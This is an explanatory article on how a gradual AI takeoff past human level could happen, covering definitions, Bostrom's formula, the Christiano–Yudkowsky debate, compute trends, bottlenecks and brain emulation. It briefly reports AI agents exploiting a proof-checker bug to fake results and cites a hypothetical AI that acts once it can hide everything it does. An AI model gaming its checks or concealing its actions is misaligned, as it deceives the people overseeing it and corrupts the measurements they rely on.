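# Routes to a gradual takeoff past human-level intelligence, and what each requires

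## What a gradual takeoff is and which routes could lead to one

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence, a takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do almost all the intellectual work a person can. The end point is superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, in almost every field. Writers disagree about how long a takeoff would last. Its length would determine how much time governments, companies and everyone else had to notice the change and respond.

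The wiki of LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines a gradual takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. The wiki calls this a soft takeoff, and other writers call it slow. An abrupt takeoff, also known as hard or fast, lasts minutes, days or months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, uses different ranges. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is therefore gradual on the wiki's scale but only moderate on Bostrom's, so forecasts should be compared by number of years rather than by label.

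The wiki gives two reasons why a machine able to improve itself might still take years to do so. The first is that the learning algorithm may need more computing power than the hardware can supply. Suppose that each step up in ability needs ten times as much computing power, and that the stock of available chips doubles every year. Each step then takes a little over three years, however capable the system has become. This reason is weaker if far more computing power than one copy needs is already available, a condition known as hardware overhang. It is strongest early on, so Anders Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), expects an early transition to be slower and more predictable than a late one.

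The wiki's other reason is that the system may need feedback from the real world, which arrives only in real time. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a crop to grow or a factory to be built. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time, meaning the time it takes to complete one cycle of the loop in which an AI system helps to produce a better one. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for a better training method, to seconds for changes to the software wrapped around a model. The seconds-long loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

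A takeoff can be fast even if the system has to wait for feedback. If each feedback loop takes a month and doubles the system's ability, twelve loops multiply that ability by about 4,000 in a year. The wiki's argument holds only if the loops are long or the gain from each one is small.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

People use "gradual" to mean that a takeoff takes a long time, that progress has no sudden jumps, or that the change is spread across the economy rather than confined to a single laboratory. A takeoff can have any one of these properties without the others.

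One way to judge continuity is to count how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, a new system delivers at once. If scores on a test have risen by two points a year and a new system gains twenty, that is a ten-year jump. A continuous takeoff has no large jumps, but it can still be very quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, and then at most another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. Whether that is gradual depends on the starting point. The takeoff lasts up to about four years from the 20% mark, but it may last only months from human level,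 where the wiki starts counting, and so be abrupt by the wiki's measure.

A gradual takeoff may even finish sooner than a sudden one. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively suggests that this would be true on average, because in a smooth takeoff each generation of AI helps build the next throughout, while in a sharp one AI isn't seriously used for AI development until near the end. The post also argues that the term "slow" has confused debates for years, which seems fair, since the term is meant to describe a takeoff without jumps.

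Takeoff speed also has a separate economic sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes how quickly capabilities improve from how quickly achieved capabilities transform the economy. Capabilities could improve rapidly inside laboratories while shops, hospitals and ministries carry on much as before, and outsiders would see little of the progress until somebody decided to deploy the result. Modest improvements that everyone adopts at once could also remake the economy without any dramatic advance in the technology.

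The best-known test for a slow takeoff is economic. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects an acceleration distributed across the broader economy or a large firm rather than a breakthrough within a small group, because a slightly worse version of AGI should be easier to build and so should come first.

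An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore means growth about six times as fast as today's, which Sarma and colleagues say would still be extremely rapid by historical standards.

The test depends on the order of events. If an economy grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years, it doubles over the four years. If it then grows by 100% in the fifth year, Christiano counts the takeoff as slow, because the four-year doubling came first. An economy that grows by 3% in each of four years gains less than 13% in all, so if it doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff is fast. In the slow case, people live through several years of obvious, accelerating change before the steepest growth begins, a warning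 that is absent from the growth figures in the fast case.

The test is a flawed measure of progress in AI itself. When AI makes up 1% of the economy, doubling its output raises total output by only 1%. AI can therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on growth figures, until it is a large enough share of the economy to dominate them. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that progress may be slow when measured by the technology but fast when measured by GDP.

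A takeoff can also pass Christiano's test and still be abrupt by the wiki's definition. Christiano expects AI systems weaker than AGI to transform the world, so the four-year doubling could be finished before AGI exists, and the passage from AGI to superintelligence could then take a few months. The test shows whether the economy would give a warning, not how long that passage lasts.

### Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement

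To reason about duration directly, Bostrom proposed a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort applied to improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom's own terms are "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, writes it as an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

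Here *I* is intelligence, *t* is time, *O* is effort and *R* is resistance. Let intelligence start at 100 in arbitrary units and resistance stay fixed at 1. If a team of constant size supplies 10 units of effort a year, intelligence rises linearly by 10 a year and reaches 200 after ten years.

If the system instead does the work itself, and effort is always a tenth of its current intelligence, the first year's gain is again 10, but the second year's is 11 and the third year's is 12.1. Its intelligence grows exponentially, at 10% a year.

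Benthall adds a case that Bostrom's argument omits, in which resistance also rises with intelligence, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first. If effort is a tenth of intelligence and resistance is a hundredth of it, the two increases cancel, so intelligence again grows by 10 a year. This growth is linear even though the system is improving itself.

| Case | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
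|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, constant resistance | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Effort grows with intelligence, constant resistance | 100 | 259 | 673 | 11,739 |
| Effort and resistance both grow with intelligence | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

So self-improvement by itself does not settle whether growth explodes. It depends on whether resistance keeps pace with effort.

Exponential growth also doesn't determine whether a takeoff is abrupt. Benthall provisionally treats any exponential rise as an intelligence explosion, but in the second row of the table intelligence takes about 24 years to grow tenfold, which is gradual. If it grew 10% a week instead, the same rise would take less than six months. The two curves have the same shape and differ only in time scale, which the formula doesn't specify.

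In practice, effort comes partly from people and partly from the system. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far off that point can be. Google's staff might spend only 0.5% of their working hours on searches. Making the search engine 10% faster would then save them 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements would come about 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to do a large share of its makers' work before this feedback speeds up improvement much.

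Bostrom himself concludes from the formula that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. He expects effort to climb once a machine reaches human level, first because success attracts money and people and later because the machine contributes its own work. He also thinks resistance will probably fall. The guide's author finds this argument unconvincing, mainly because Bostrom never shows why the feedback should be strong before crossover, or why crossover should be close.

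There are also no agreed units for intelligence, effort or resistance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether intelligence will "grow exponentially" therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. Calendar time does not have this problem, which is a good reason to define a gradual takeoff by its length rather than by the shape of a curve.

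### The three routes

LessWrong's wiki lists three methods that could produce a gradual takeoff by building slowly on human-level intelligence: AGI made as software, whole brain emulation, and biological enhancement of human cognition. Bostrom's list of paths to superintelligence, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises it, also includes brain–computer interfaces and better networks and organisations. The wiki's list doesn't quite fit its own definition of a takeoff, which covers only an AGI becoming superintelligent. Enhanced people are not an AGI, so they belong on the list only if a takeoff means any passage from human-level to greatly superhuman intelligence, whether on chips or in living brains.

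Each route has prerequisites, which are capabilities it cannot begin without. Brain emulation, for example, requires a way to image brain tissue in fine detail. Other advances only speed a route up. After the first emulation, cheaper computers would make emulations faster and more numerous.

On the software route, programmers build systems that learn, and improve them version by version until they match people and then surpass them. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom described several ways to do this. Developers might borrow principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, which he calls neuromorphic AI, or work top-down from mathematics. They might also rely on large amounts of computing power, for instance by letting programs evolve, since hardware can partly substitute for insight. With any of these methods, the finished system would probably need to learn, handle uncertainty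 and form concepts, and developers would need enough computing power to train and run it. To improve itself, the system would also need to be skilled at AI research. AI systems can already do some of this work, and Sarma and colleagues mention code generation, experiment design and literature review.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then traces the neurons and their connections to produce a map, or connectome. Researchers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large computer. This requires the ability to scan the brain, a way to translate the images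 into a working model, and enough hardware to run the simulation. Bostrom holds that the project needs very sophisticated technology but no deep new theory. Critics doubt this, because it is unclear how much biological detail the model must contain. A successful emulation would begin at human level, and engineers could then try to improve it as they improve other software.

Biological enhancement means raising human cognitive ability by changing or assisting living brains, mainly through genetics. Better diet and public health can help, but Bostrom expects their returns to diminish steeply, and those from drugs to diminish too. Genetic methods should get easier as techniques improve, then harder once the large gains have been made. They require knowing which genetic variants raise ability and having a safe way to select or edit them. They are also slow, and better laboratory techniques can't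 speed them up much, because the children have to grow up. If a generation takes 25 years, two rounds of enhancement take half a century. This makes biological enhancement the most certain of the three routes to be gradual, though it may not reach superintelligence unaided. In The Conversation, Bostrom argues that machines can ultimately process information far better than any biological brain, even an enhanced one, and that smarter people would make machines overtake them sooner. He still finds the route attractive, because more competent people would then be overseeing the change.

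## The case for software that improves step by step

The software route begins with ordinary AI development. Companies release systems that are each somewhat better than the last, until one counts as AGI, and the next few versions go further. People who hold this view don't expect a particular day when machines overtake humans, because by the time AGI arrives, machines will have been ahead at some tasks and behind at others for years.

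In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a system as AGI if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models already are. To count as superintelligent, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. The gap between these two levels leaves room for many intermediate versions, but people disagree about whether developers will pass through them one by one and whether those versions will matter.

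### Whether a slightly worse system comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AGI is easier to build and so will come first. He also argues that an AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims hold, very powerful AI will have already transformed the world by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives.

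Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through this argument passage by passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long expected an abrupt takeoff, accepted that precursors always exist but denied that their effects are proportionate. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it went critical, it was almost critical but of little use. Two reactors can be nearly identical in their engineering, yet the reaction dies out in one where each fission sets off 0.99 others on average and grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations in one where each sets off 1.01.

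Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave in the same way. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. An AI's effects can also depend on thresholds in its surroundings. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the vaccine still has to go through long trials and approvals. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason not to act, but it might act once it could hide everything.

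Chimpanzees are the hardest case for Christiano's view, because they share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Abilities that aren't selected for can change abruptly, but AI developers select for usefulness directly, so it should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that this explains why AI development might differ from evolution but doesn't show that it will. He argues that a modest number of genetic changes opened up a huge range of new skills at once, so designs that generalise that widely do exist, and a laboratory could stumble on one. He concedes that gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by many small adjustments, picks up shallow patterns across broad areas, which is somewhat closer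 to the path Christiano describes.

Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent leaps may come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose a job has ten steps and the system must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole job rises from 11% to 60%. Christiano's supporters can fairly say that the technology improved continuously, since the underlying skill rose only modestly. But an employer who pays only for finished jobs would still see a jump, which is roughly Yudkowsky's point about thresholds.

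So far, the technology has developed more as Christiano expected. According to research that Genewein and colleagues cite, most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency came from an accumulation of incremental changes, and only a minority came from breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The economic effects look more like what Yudkowsky expected. AI systems now prove well-known conjectures, but world output is still growing at about its usual rate. The period of rapid growth that Christiano expects could still come before AGI, but the evidence so far weakens the assumption that impressive precursors transform the world as soon as they exist.

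### Many services instead of one mind

A last missing part matters most if AGI is a single program. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks superintelligence need not take that form. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Developing new services is also one of these tasks, and it can be divided into interpreting what a client wants, suggesting a design, building and testing the service, and upgrading it once people are using it. As the collection grows, it comes to cover nearly everything people want done. The collection as a whole can then become superintelligent even if no single service is a general agent with aims of its own.

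Drexler argues that AI can improve step by step because AI research consists of tasks that people now perform. If AI can automate human tasks one at a time, it can automate these too, so each advance makes the next a little quicker. No program has to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks self-rewriting agents are strictly harder to build than services that automate individual tasks, so he expects the services first. He also thinks the services would leave such agents with little to add. A translation service might need deep knowledge of chemistry or history to translate well, but its task still ends when the translation is done.

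In this model AI improves step by step, but Drexler makes no assumption about how fast. He thinks basic AI technology could improve very quickly while people supervise the applications built from it. Concluding from his work that a takeoff will last decades requires a further assumption about pace.

Drexler's separation of development from use has held up well, since developers train a model and then deploy it with its internal parameters fixed. AI systems have specialised less than he imagined. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's groups of AI agents are often one general model with different instructions, and that much of the gain comes from working in parallel. A better general model therefore improves many services at once, which makes a broad jump more likely than if thousands of separate services each had to improve on their own.

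### Adoption as a speed limit

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look outside the laboratory for what limits the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their 2025 essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Each stage has its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider most of generative AI's advances so far to be inventions.

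Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a comparison. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. The technology publisher O'Reilly concludes more generally that the pace of adoption determines the pace of technological change, and that economic, social and infrastructure factors slow adoption.

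Poor reliability is one reason for buyers to wait. In a paper announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents that each get 95% of cases right can differ in reliability. If one always fails on the same kind of case, the buyer can send those cases to a person. If the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does, and most of the saving disappears.

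In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the claim to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, so institutions have many chances to shape the outcome even if capabilities advance quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations change slowly, particularly where safety is at stake. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these sound observations to play down how much AI will change.

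The important question for the length of a takeoff is whether AGI can be developed in an ivory tower, as the subtitle of *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, puts it. If a system can learn to do most human work only by doing it in real offices and hospitals, slow adoption will also slow the growth of intelligence, and the adoption argument supports a gradual takeoff. If a company can reach AGI with simulations and its own staff, adoption only determines when everyone else feels the effects. The argument then supports a gradual economic transition, which could follow a takeoff that took months.

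The argument is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's, because if diffusion takes decades, a slightly worse AGI will not have transformed the world before the full version arrives. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that regulation and institutional habit absorb most of the effect of today's AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the economy to stay on trend until some system is capable enough to get around these obstacles, and by then it would be too late to respond.

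### How fast the inputs are growing

All of these arguments assume that AI systems keep getting better. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of the main input to that improvement, effective compute, which is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Three trends increase it. Better manufacturing has multiplied the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Spending on hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year over the past decade. Over the same decade, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. One measure of this last trend is the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a program that set a record for image recognition in 2012.

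The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run 10 billion copies, more than the number of people alive.

The estimate is sensitive to each factor. Genewein and colleagues also cite a study that puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which would make the ten-year total more than 3,000 times larger. In their pessimistic case, spending stops growing, but better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold each year.

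| Years from now | Effective compute, if it grows tenfold a year | Cost of AI work that costs $1 billion today, if it falls fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times today's | $250 million |
| 3 | 1,000 times | $16 million |
| 6 | 1 million times | $244,000 |
| 8 | 100 million times | $15,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion times | just under $1,000 |

The figures in the right-hand column don't depend on new abilities. Even if researchers never built a better model than today's best, anyone could afford within a decade to do what only the richest laboratories can do now. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation, by analogy with the factory. They add that actual savings may be smaller, because more capable systems may need far more computing power and companies may use much of the new supply for research.

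The length of the takeoff depends on how much more intelligence each increase in computing power brings. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step in ability, then tenfold growth a year yields one step a year, a steady pace that easily counts as gradual. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year, and within a few years a system would be far past human level. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. In a model of an earlier stage, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. At tenfold growth a year, that increase would take four years.

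### Four ways past human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, and they expect progress on several at once. The most familiar is scaling, which means more computing power, larger models and more data. Only scaling has a long enough record for forecasters to fit a curve to. Brute force alone fails in nearly every real domain, including chess, where strong programs search only a tiny part of the possible games and rely on learned judgement for the rest. Scaling could also work without making any individual system smarter, since millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would together arguably amount to superintelligence. In that case, the uncertainty is whether companies can keep finding the money, chips and energy.

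A second possibility is a new paradigm, meaning a more drastic change than the usual yearly refinements. Researchers might replace the transformer, move to hardware that works more like neurons, or find a training method that needs far less data. Nobody can forecast such a change. A gradual takeoff is also least assured on this pathway, because a method that made existing chips a thousand times more productive would deliver three years of growth in effective compute at once.

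Groups of AI agents could become more capable than any member, as companies and research institutes are more capable than any employee. AI groups would have some advantages over human ones. A human chief executive cannot talk with every employee, so companies need layers of managers, but an AI chief executive more or less could. Researchers don't yet know how much a group of near-identical copies gains beyond speed. Copies of one model all know the same things, so they lack the varied knowledge that human organisations benefit from.

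The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms by analogy with human history. AI can improve its own code and hardware designs, as evolution changed genes. It can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions from which later systems learn, as people learn from books. Agents can also divide their work and use the time saved to expand and specialise further. Only the first mechanism requires an AI to redesign AI. The second may already be under way, because developers train new models partly on the output of older ones.

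### Seven things that could slow it down

In their report, Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks for these pathways. They treat the severity of each as an open research question and describe developments that might relieve it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new material for training | Simulations, self-generated data, methods that learn from less |
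| Resources | Money, chips, energy and sites cannot grow fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, large-scale construction |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods never reach AGI, whatever developers add | Extensions of current methods, or a new paradigm |
| Harder research | Each further advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers that are numerous and cheap |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Groups of systems, or learning by direct interaction with the world |
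| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability beyond human level | AI that writes tests and assists human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Commercial pressure and rivalry between states |

Economists have estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. According to the report, if artificial researchers were as good as human ones, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many in about 15 months, or in about two years if spending on hardware stopped growing. This comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster research would use them up sooner. Artificial researchers would also still have to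 wait for experiments.

Resource limits are partly physical. Chips in a large cluster spend time moving data between memory and processors and between machines. As models grow, this can take longer than the calculations themselves, so each extra chip adds less. Whether investors would keep paying depends on what AI earns, which depends on adoption. If businesses are slow to buy, laboratories will have less money for the next round of scaling, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument may bear on capability after all.

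The abstraction barrier is the most speculative of the seven. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, proposes that a system trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot discover fundamentally new ones. The report's example is a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, which seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. But no one in that period could have done so either, which weakens the example. The theory took thousands of people more than two centuries of experiment and argument. If AI systems have to go through a similar process, checking each new concept against the physical world, they would progress at closer to the speed of experimental science than the speed of computing. That would be one of the better reasons to expect a gradual takeoff.

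Unlike the other routes to a gradual takeoff, slowdown by regulation is a choice. Licensing rules, compulsory testing and temporary bans could slow the takeoff even if the technology allowed a faster one. Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will manage to coordinate these measures, since a state that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

### What software could do by December 2026

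Several prerequisites are now in place. AI systems learn from very large amounts of material, have enough computing power to run in large numbers, and can work on hard problems for long periods. Genewein and colleagues list results including AI systems moving Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI systems also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. An OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). So the group pathway already works for at least one kind of problem.

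A computer can check each of these achievements, whether by verifying a formal proof, running a converted program against its tests, or confirming that a security flaw is real. The system therefore gets a clear result and can try again as often as its computing resources allow. Much human work can't be checked this way. It may take years to learn whether a business strategy or a diagnosis was right, so results in mathematics and code probably overstate how close AI is to doing everything else.

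Continual learning is the clearest gap. A new employee who is corrected on Monday usually remembers on Tuesday, but a deployed model has fixed parameters and must be shown the correction again, for instance in a file of notes. Further training is risky because a network that learns new material can lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the practical limitations of present models. They report a fairly broad consensus that reaching AGI will require adding such abilities to the basic recipe. People disagree about whether longer memories and better note-keeping will be enough or whether the design itself has to change.

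Copies of a model can share what they learn, so if developers solved continual learning outright, millions of deployed copies could start pooling their experience almost at once. Of the abilities still missing, continual learning looks like the best candidate for Yudkowsky's twentieth insight. If it instead arrives through partial fixes that each help somewhat, as most improvements have so far, Christiano's account of gradual progress will fit better.

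Researchers have estimated that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human text later this decade, and models trained carelessly on their own output get worse. But developers now rely heavily on data that models generate under closer control. They set a model problems in simulated environments, let it spend extra computing power on finding good answers, and train the next model on the best of them. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in much this way, by playing against itself. Genewein and colleagues report that this later training has begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. More computing power therefore produces more data in areas with a good simulator or checker, but the shortage remains in others.

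Measuring ability beyond human level is the least settled of all. Tests quickly become too easy. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. Tests can also be flawed. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI had concluded this popular programming test was no longer useful, partly because many of the items it audited rejected correct solutions.

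A system under strong pressure to score well will tend to find such faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others. A developer who trained the next model on those scores would have taught it to cheat. Genewein and colleagues suggest measuring advanced systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to fake. Such feedback is sparse and slow to arrive, so systems that depended on it would improve slowly.

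## The case for emulating human brains

On the software route, researchers have to find designs that work, and nobody knows how many discoveries that will take. Supporters of whole brain emulation hope to avoid this problem by copying a human brain, which already has the intelligence they want. An accurate enough copy should think as the original does, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

The idea of emulating a human brain is decades old. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a specialist workshop in Oxford, credits the computer scientist Ralph Merkle with the first careful analysis, in 1989. Around the same time, the roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his book *Mind Children*, which describes software replacing a conscious brain one neuron at a time. The economist Robin Hanson was the first to study how the ability to copy minds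 would affect an economy.

Supporters distinguish between knowing how a system's parts behave and knowing why the whole works. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation needs a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which each one changes over time, but not an account of how those changes add up to reasoning. Emulators of old games consoles work this way. A programmer reproduces what the console's processor does with each instruction, and thousands of games then run correctly, even though the programmer has never read their code.

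Progress should also be easier to measure. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that AI researchers have no clear measure of how far they are from success, whereas an emulation project has a well-defined goal. Its managers can measure how much tissue a microscope scans in a year and how many neurons a computer can run. If either is the bottleneck, they can buy more machines, which is much more reliable than funding research in the hope of an insight.

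Copying a brain without understanding it takes a great deal of computing power. Moravec compared the retina with image-processing programs that do a similar job, then scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. A copy that uses simplified neurons needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If both figures are right, the copy needs roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as programs that do the same job, because its builders don't know what they could leave out.

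Supporters acknowledge that the project is difficult and requires some neuroscience. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calls it hugely ambitious and far outside current capabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers need some understanding of brain function to know which features of the tissue matter and to recognise when a model is malfunctioning.

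### How much detail to copy

A console emulator can ignore the electrons in the original circuits, because the console's behaviour depends only on ones and zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Emulating a brain is practical only if it has a similar cut-off, a scale below which details affect behaviour only through a few summary quantities. For example, the chemistry inside a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, might matter only through the strength and timing of the signal. Some systems, like turbulent fluids, have no cut-off, and nobody can predict their large swirls without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like this.

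The roadmap lists eleven possible levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum physics. For most of them, it estimates the computing resources needed to emulate a human brain in real time. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and an exabyte is a thousand petabytes.

| What the model represents | Memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ |
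| Individual neurons that fire, and their connections | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of each neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² |
| The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ |
| Every individual molecule | 310 million exabytes | 10⁴³ |

Finer models need more computing power but less theory. Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, so a molecular model would need little further insight, but no foreseeable computer could run it. The coarsest models would run on modest hardware, but their builders would first have to work out what each brain region computes, which is the kind of theory this route is supposed to avoid.

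In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants expected the right level to lie between firing neurons and small molecules, the second and fourth rows of the table. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two others thought early emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. Researchers still haven't settled which level is needed, and the fourth row requires ten million times as many operations as the second.

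### What changed between 2008 and 2025

The roadmap has the same three stages as Bostrom's later outline: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. To scan the brain, technicians must cut and image the tissue while keeping track of which fibre continues where. To interpret the scan, software must correct distortions in the images and estimate how strongly and quickly each synapse acts. The simulation needs a virtual body and surroundings, which add little to the computing load.

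*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, into three required capabilities: recording the activity of living brains, mapping the wiring of dead ones, and combining the two in a digital model. This division merges scanning and interpretation into a single capability and makes recording a separate requirement.

A wiring map omits many of the values needed to emulate a brain. Electron microscope images show that one neuron connects to another, but not how readily the second neuron fires or how quickly it recovers. Many different settings can produce similar behaviour, so modellers need recordings to choose between them and further recordings to check the result. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers might deduce these properties from the scan itself, but listed whether this was possible among the main uncertainties.

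For human brains, recording is the hardest of the three. Sampling all 86 billion neurons 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons at around 20 samples a second. They also work only in animals, because the neurons must be genetically changed to glow when active. In people, surgeons using the densest electrode probes have recorded about a hundred neurons at once from a single insertion. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at this resolution will never be feasible.

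They propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply this to scans of larger brains. This would return to the hope of 2008, but it weakens the claim that emulation depends mainly on instruments, because the project needs a reliable rule for predicting how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Such a rule is far less than a theory of intelligence, but finding it would still be a scientific discovery, which more microscopes don't guarantee.

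*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Games companies and AI laboratories pay for better computers whether or not anyone emulates a brain, but hardly anyone outside the field needs a machine that can slice and track an entire human brain.

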